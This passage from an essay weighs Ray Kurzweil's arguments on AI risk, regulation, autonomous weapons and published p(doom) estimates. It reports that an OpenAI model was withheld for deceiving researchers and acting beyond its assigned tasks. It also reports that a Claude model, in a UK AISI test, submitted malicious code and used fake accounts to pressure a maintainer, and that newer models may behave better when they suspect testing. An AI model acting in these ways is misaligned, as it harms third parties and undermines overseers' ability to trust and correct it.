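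The resemblance is looser than that, because neither the companies' promises nor the order required a developer to be able to explain why its system had caused harm. The companies promised measures such as outside testing and public reports on what their models can and cannot do. The order required the attorney general to report on AI in criminal justice.

Kurzweil endorses efforts to make AI's decisions easier to understand but doubts that they will be enough. He writes that if a program far better than any human at the board game Go explained its moves, even the best player in the world would not fully understand them. Likewise, he argues, people will not fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them.

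He is probably right about full understanding, but safety may require much less. In the vault example, people could reject the plan if they got an honest answer about whether the camera was showing something false, even if they didn't know how the tampering worked. Principle 8 sets a higher standard, because a defendant deserves reasons that another person can examine. If nobody can follow a superintelligent AI's reasons, the principle seems to rule out using one to decide cases.

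### Arms races and autonomous weapons

Under principle 18, countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Under principle 23, people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ideals and for the benefit of all humanity, not of one state or organization. Kurzweil praises both principles but expects military powers to have strong incentives to race for superintelligence, because it could be decisive in war and enormously profitable. He adds that a race would make misuse more likely and could lead developers to neglect alignment.

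He also doubts that people would want their own side to obey a ban on autonomous weapons if hostile forces ignored it. He suggests that they would want an "even more intelligent capability" if an enemy sent advanced AI-controlled war machines. He considers this the main reason that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has gained little support. As of 2024, he writes, China was the only major military power to have endorsed the campaign, and China later clarified that it wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development. He suspects that its motives were mostly strategic.

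This reasoning also drives arms races. If each side wants the more intelligent weapon, each gives the other a reason to build a better one, and both may end up less safe. Kurzweil gives a good reason for a country not to disarm alone, but his example does not count against a ban that both sides observe and can verify. Verification would be difficult, however, because the difference between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be mostly software, which inspectors cannot see from outside and an army could install quickly.

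Kurzweil also argues that "human control" is less clear than it seems. If people authorized an AI to stop an incoming nuclear attack, they would have to decide how much discretion to give it, and an AI capable of stopping the attack could also be used offensively. The brain-computer links he expects in the 2030s would make it even harder to say what counts as a human decision.

### What governments have done since

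Kurzweil thinks it is very difficult to restrict any fundamental AI capability, but in 2024 he saw "encouraging signs" that governments were taking the challenge seriously. He cited the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries pledged to prioritize safety, as well as a United Nations resolution and the European Union's AI Act. This was another change from 2005, when he discussed regulation mainly as a cause of delay. He added that much would depend on how governments implemented these initiatives and how quickly they could learn from their mistakes.

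The results so far are not very encouraging. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. In July 2026, the EU amended its AI Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026). Those systems include AI that helps judges interpret the facts and the law, so the EU has delayed some of the rules closest to principle 8. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, starting in December 2026, so legislators can evidently act quickly against a narrow and familiar harm.

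Trump and President Xi Jinping of China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reports in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reports in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentions this. It is good that both governments accept the idea of human control, but they have not publicly settled what it means, which is the difficulty Kurzweil raised.

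In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went beyond guiding principles and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This is a form of relinquishment much broader than any Kurzweil has accepted.

### The market and an unreleased model

Kurzweil still argues that each step toward superintelligence must win acceptance in the market, which gives developers strong incentives to make AI beneficial. In 2005 he believed this would provide "the most constructive environment" for technology to embody human values, but in 2024 he calls it only "one hopeful argument".

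OpenAI gave the argument a useful test on September 28, 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model was not quite safe enough to release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarized a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks.

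OpenAI gave up a model it had planned to sell within weeks, so commercial pressure does not always outweigh caution. But customers had no part in the decision. They might well have bought the model, because OpenAI expected it to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. They would also have had trouble noticing the problem, since a deceptive model can appear to be doing good work.

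Kurzweil could fairly reply that companies test their models partly because they fear losing customers. But that fear protects people only from faults that customers would eventually discover and care about, and only if it outweighs the pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI released another model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, "AI #195", November 2026).

### Knowing human values and acting on them

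Kurzweil has broadened his argument that AI "will *be* us" since 2005, when he emphasized AI inside people's bodies and brains. In the 2024 adaptation, he also argues that AI will reflect human values because it is emerging from a deeply integrated economy, and that people already form a "human-machine civilization". The broader argument can apply to today's AI, which runs mostly in data centers but learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

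A test in July 2026 showed that this may guarantee little. "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the model often said that attacking would be harmful when they asked it separately.

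The model had evidently learned something about human values but did not reliably act on what it had learned. The researchers had turned off its safeguards against cyberattacks and given it internet access, so the test does not measure how often ordinary users would see such behavior. The result still counts against the idea that AI will act on human values because it comes from human civilization. It also suggests a limit to eliciting latent knowledge, since an AI can correctly answer a question about harm and then do the harmful thing.

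Newer Claude models attacked less often, which may mean that Anthropic's training is improving. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might disappear when a model believes the situation is real.

### Who should have the technology

In 2014 Kurzweil took comfort that AI was in "1 billion or 2 billion hands" rather than one or two. Ten years later, he concludes that people should aim to have the powers of AI "broadly distributed", so that what AI does reflects everyone's values, not just a few people's. The best reason for this is that it might stop one government or company from using superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Principle 23 addresses the same danger, as did Hibbard.

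But broad distribution fits badly with Kurzweil's point that AI is dual-use. The effects of a powerful technology do not average out the way votes do. If one person in ten million wanted to cause mass deaths, a billion users would include a hundred such people, and the good intentions of the rest would not make them harmless. The others could use AI for defense, but as with pathogens and nanobots, the defense would have to be ready in time.

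Alignment does not remove this problem, and may make it worse. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is that superintelligence would confer great power and make dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not an AI ever escapes control. An AI aligned only with its user's wishes would help a terrorist as faithfully as it would help a doctor. To prevent that, it would have to refuse some requests, and somebody would have to decide which.

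The risks of distributing AI widely, as Kurzweil wants, depend on whether people receive a model's weights or only access to the model. OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because it alone had the model. If it had published the weights before finding the problem, it could not have taken them back. Companies can instead let billions of people use AI through company servers, where they can refuse dangerous requests and withdraw a faulty model. This is safer against misuse, but it lets a few companies decide what everyone else may do with AI, which is the concentration of power Kurzweil wants to avoid.

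## Cautious optimism compared with estimates of doom

Kurzweil calls himself "cautiously optimistic" but does not say how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. The nearest he seems to have come to a number is the "better than even chance" of survival that Joy quoted in 2000.

In October 2024 Peter Diamandis, who cofounded Singularity University with Kurzweil, told him that Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton saw a 20% chance of a bad outcome, and asked what he thought. According to the transcript in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil gave no estimate of his own and replied that he dealt with the question a lot in his book. When Diamandis asked again, Kurzweil said that there would be problems, just as fire cooks food but also burns people. He added that people who worry about AI assume they will have only today's tools for dealing with it.

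At a conference in Barcelona the following March, he said he was "not totally optimistic" and mentioned superpowers that might use AI to control people. When the moderator asked whether people would lose control of AI itself, he said that online information was getting more positive and that people gain better methods for solving problems as they create new ones. The point about online information has little to do with losing control.

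In the *TIME* adaptation, Kurzweil writes that "we are not doomed to failure" in controlling these dangers. This would be true at any probability of failure below 100%. It also leaves open what would count as failure, over what period, and how far success depends on people doing what he recommends.

### Published estimates

Others have been more specific, and Bostrom (2009) collected several early estimates. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries, relying partly on the "doomsday argument", which is disputed reasoning about how many people will ever live. The astronomer Martin Rees thought present civilization had no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century, though it could end without everyone dying. The legal scholar Richard Posner gave no number but called the risk "significant". In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom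 thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Their survey is the closest match to Kurzweil's chapter because they asked about AI, nanotechnology and engineered pandemics separately. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, published his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020).

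The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. For several months, 80 experts debated 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The two groups still disagreed widely at the end. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave no percentage in their 2025 book, but its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is close to a literal statement of their view. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his estimate in September 2026.

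| Date | Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Time horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Leslie | Human extinction | Five centuries | 30% |
| 2002 | Bostrom | Existential disaster | None given | At least 25% |
| 2003 | Rees | End of present civilization | By 2100 | At least 50% |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom's conference survey (medians) | Human extinction | By 2100 | AI 5%; nanotechnology weapons 5%; nanotechnology accident 0.5%; engineered pandemic 2%; all causes 19% |
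| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | AI 10%; engineered pandemic 3%; all causes 17% |
| 2022 | Tournament experts (medians) | Human extinction | By 2100 | AI 3%; all causes 6% |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters (medians) | Human extinction | By 2100 | AI 0.38%; all causes 1% |
| 2023 | AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | 100 years | Median 5%; mean 14.4% |
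| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods | None given | Near certainty |
| 2026 | Hubinger | Human extinction from AI | 10 years | Over 10% |

The 2008 respondents thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction. This agrees with Kurzweil's view that sabotage is a greater danger than accidents. They also thought these weapons were as dangerous as AI. Few people would rate the two equally now, and Ord's table of risks has no separate row for nanotechnology.

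The estimates up to 2022 are mainly of historical interest, because people made them before ChatGPT came out. Even the tournament's participants badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it an 8.6% chance. It reached that level in July 2025. This doesn't show that their estimates of the danger were wrong, but anyone whose low estimate for AI depended on slow progress would have to raise it.

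### Why the figures are hard to compare

Hubinger's 10% and the AI researchers' median of 5% cover very different periods, so they may be further apart than they look. A 10% risk in every decade would add up to about 65% over a century. Hubinger may expect the danger to pass if people survive the next ten years, in which case his figure for the century would be much lower, though it could not be below 10%.

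The estimates also cover different outcomes. If AI permanently took all power away from people but left them alive, AI Impacts' respondents could count that as a catastrophe, but the tournament's forecasters could not count it as extinction. Someone who gives a low estimate of extinction can still worry about AI. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others.

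Kurzweil's idea of a good outcome also complicates the comparison. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* describes his career as an attempt to correct the picture of AI as an external threat. He expects human thinking to be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s, which he would call a success but some people would call the end of humanity. He could therefore give a lower estimate of doom than someone who expected the same events.

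Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty of catastrophe applies only if somebody builds superintelligence. A person who agreed with them, but saw a 40% chance that governments would prevent it from being built, would put the overall chance of catastrophe at about 60%. Ord's estimates, by contrast, already allow for the possibility that people will take the dangers seriously and respond. He thought the risk would be considerably higher if people carried on as usual.

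### Objections to p(doom)

AI researchers use "p(doom)" to mean a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* states that there is no scientific way to determine it. Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the risk is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing.

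Some of the figures are far more precise than the evidence allows. Axios gives the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, while TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* adds four more nines. Humanity's chance of surviving is ten thousand times as high under the first figure as under the second, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could decide between them.

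AI Impacts' survey has a similar problem. Some respondents were asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked about AI causing the same outcome in any way gave a median of 5%. One cause cannot be more likely than all causes together, so at least some of the answers must depend on how AI Impacts worded the question.

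Still, people have to make decisions about AI before they can have better evidence. Bostrom defines the probability of a risk as "the best current subjective estimate", and such an estimate can be reasonable without being a measurement. But weather forecasters can learn how good their estimates are by checking whether it rained, while nobody will ever be able to compare a hundred predictions of extinction with the results.

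The numbers are therefore better evidence of how worried people are than of how much danger they face. But the same objection applies to Kurzweil, because "cautiously optimistic" is also a guess about the odds, and its vagueness makes it harder to criticize. Even the lowest estimate in the table, a 0.38% chance of extinction, is equivalent on average to about 31 million deaths in a world of about 8.2 billion people.

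### The nuclear precedent

Kurzweil offers a precedent, the avoidance of nuclear war, instead of odds. In a 2023 talk, he recalled elementary school drills in which children got under their desks to prepare for a nuclear war. "We're all still here," he said. In the *TIME* adaptation, he writes that most people around him thought such a war almost inevitable, and that humanity "found the wisdom to refrain" from it. In 2005 he had cited estimates by President Kennedy, who reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 33% and 50%, and by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had earlier thought a nuclear war close to certain.

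The absence of war does not show that Kennedy was wrong, because he estimated that people had between a one-half and a two-thirds chance of getting through the crisis.

The longer record is only a little more informative. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in every year from 1945 to 2024, the chance of getting through all 79 years without one would have been 0.99^79, or about 45%. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance would have been 0.999^79, or about 92%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 1945 should therefore have given the lower one a probability of about 67% by 2024. That is weak evidence for choosing between rates with such different consequences. Over the next century, the higher rate would give a 63% chance of war and the lower rate about 10%.

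The 79 years without a nuclear war are strong evidence against the fatalism Kurzweil grew up with. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of going that long without one would have been about 1 in 4,000. So he is right that a disaster can look almost inevitable to sensible people and still not happen. But his precedent does not show that the danger was small, or that it is small now.

It is even weaker evidence about extinction, which would leave no one to record it. Anyone who looks back will find that their species has survived so far, whether the risk was low or they were very lucky. This matters less for the nuclear record, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

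Kurzweil credits wisdom with preventing nuclear war, but luck also played a part. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, but another officer might have guessed differently.

The reduction in nuclear arsenals is better evidence of good management. A Cato Institute review of Kurzweil's 2024 book puts the number of active warheads at about 9,440, down from 64,449 in 1986. Kurzweil also expects AI to make command systems less vulnerable to false alarms like Petrov's. The reviewer objects that Kurzweil ignores the risk of an advanced AI starting a nuclear war itself. Kurzweil's own warning about AI and nuclear defense is mainly about misuse.

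### What reviewers objected to

Rich (2024), reviewing *The Singularity Is Nearer* for the *New York Times*, complained that Kurzweil answers gloomy possibilities with very broad assurances. Kurzweil promises that life will be profoundly better "if we can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges", and Rich thought the "if" left out nearly everything that mattered. He also quoted Kurzweil's remark that "society will adapt" and concluded that, at its most extreme, "optimism becomes fatalism."

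The charge of fatalism is partly fair. In a 2003 statement in The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil said that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "cannot be stopped" and that "there is no alternative" to a race between defenses and dangers. But he also asks for better defenses and alignment research, which he would have no reason to do if he thought the outcome was fixed.

Honigmann called Kurzweil "a master of all sciences except politics." He cites, for example, Kurzweil's recommendation of a thoughtful re-evaluation of regulations to deal with 3D-printed guns that scanners cannot detect. Honigmann expects every technology in the book to create losers faster than it improves society as a whole, and he doubts that political systems are getting better at handling this. This objection is serious because Kurzweil himself considers better governance the most important way to keep AI safe. The Cato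 Institute's reviewer largely shares Kurzweil's preference for letting innovation go ahead without prior permission, but worries that it may be naive and that Kurzweil overlooks governments that would use AI against their own people.

One reader, who otherwise liked the book, complained that the chapter did not address the people most worried about these dangers. He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who warns about engineered pandemics. The *TIME* adaptation mentions none of them. Kurzweil knew of the first two, because his 2005 book discusses Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI and Bostrom's suggestion that people may be living in a simulation that someone could turn off.

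Kurzweil takes up some ideas from people who are more worried about AI. According to the Cato Institute, the 2024 chapter divides the risks of superintelligence into misuse; "outer misalignment", in which the instructions people give an AI fail to match what they want; and "inner misalignment", in which the AI learns undesirable ways of pursuing its goal. Alignment researchers use the same distinctions, but describing the problems does not answer people who think nobody will solve them in time. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the research on eliciting latent knowledge that Kurzweil finds promising, is much more worried than Kurzweil. According to Axios, he wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die".

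### The same odds and different decisions

Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction thinks humanity will probably survive, and could honestly claim to be an optimist. But as Axios points out, almost nobody would board a plane with those odds. Kurzweil and the people who alarm him may therefore disagree less about the odds than about what to do about them.

People with similar estimates make very different choices. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and according to TweakTown he wants to push ahead because the good outcomes are more likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". Anthropic builds the technology, but Franzen reports that Amodei has called for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" its development. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it was gambling with people's lives.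 Hubinger publicly supported Coxon's warning while leading one of Anthropic's research teams.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere. According to Goertzel's (2015) summary, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues for heavy regulation and perhaps for limiting advanced AI work to a small group of government-approved researchers. Kurzweil wants AI spread widely and sees developing it further as a "moral imperative".

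To choose between these positions, people need to know how large the risk is, how much a delay would reduce it, and what harm the delay would do. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. With 8.2 billion people alive, that would save about 410 million lives on average. About 600 million people would die of all causes during those ten years. Counting only people alive today, the pause would lead to more deaths than it prevented if AI could otherwise have prevented more than about two thirds of those 600 million deaths.

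Most people would consider that extremely unlikely, but Kurzweil might not. He told the Barcelona audience that by around 2032, medical progress would add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passed, as long as they kept up with it. If he is right, even a short delay would be extremely harmful. But the case for going ahead quickly is much weaker if his date is off by a few decades, and he was off by at least several years about antiviral nanobots. Anyone who also counts future generations has a much stronger reason to wait, because a ten-year pause would only postpone the benefits.
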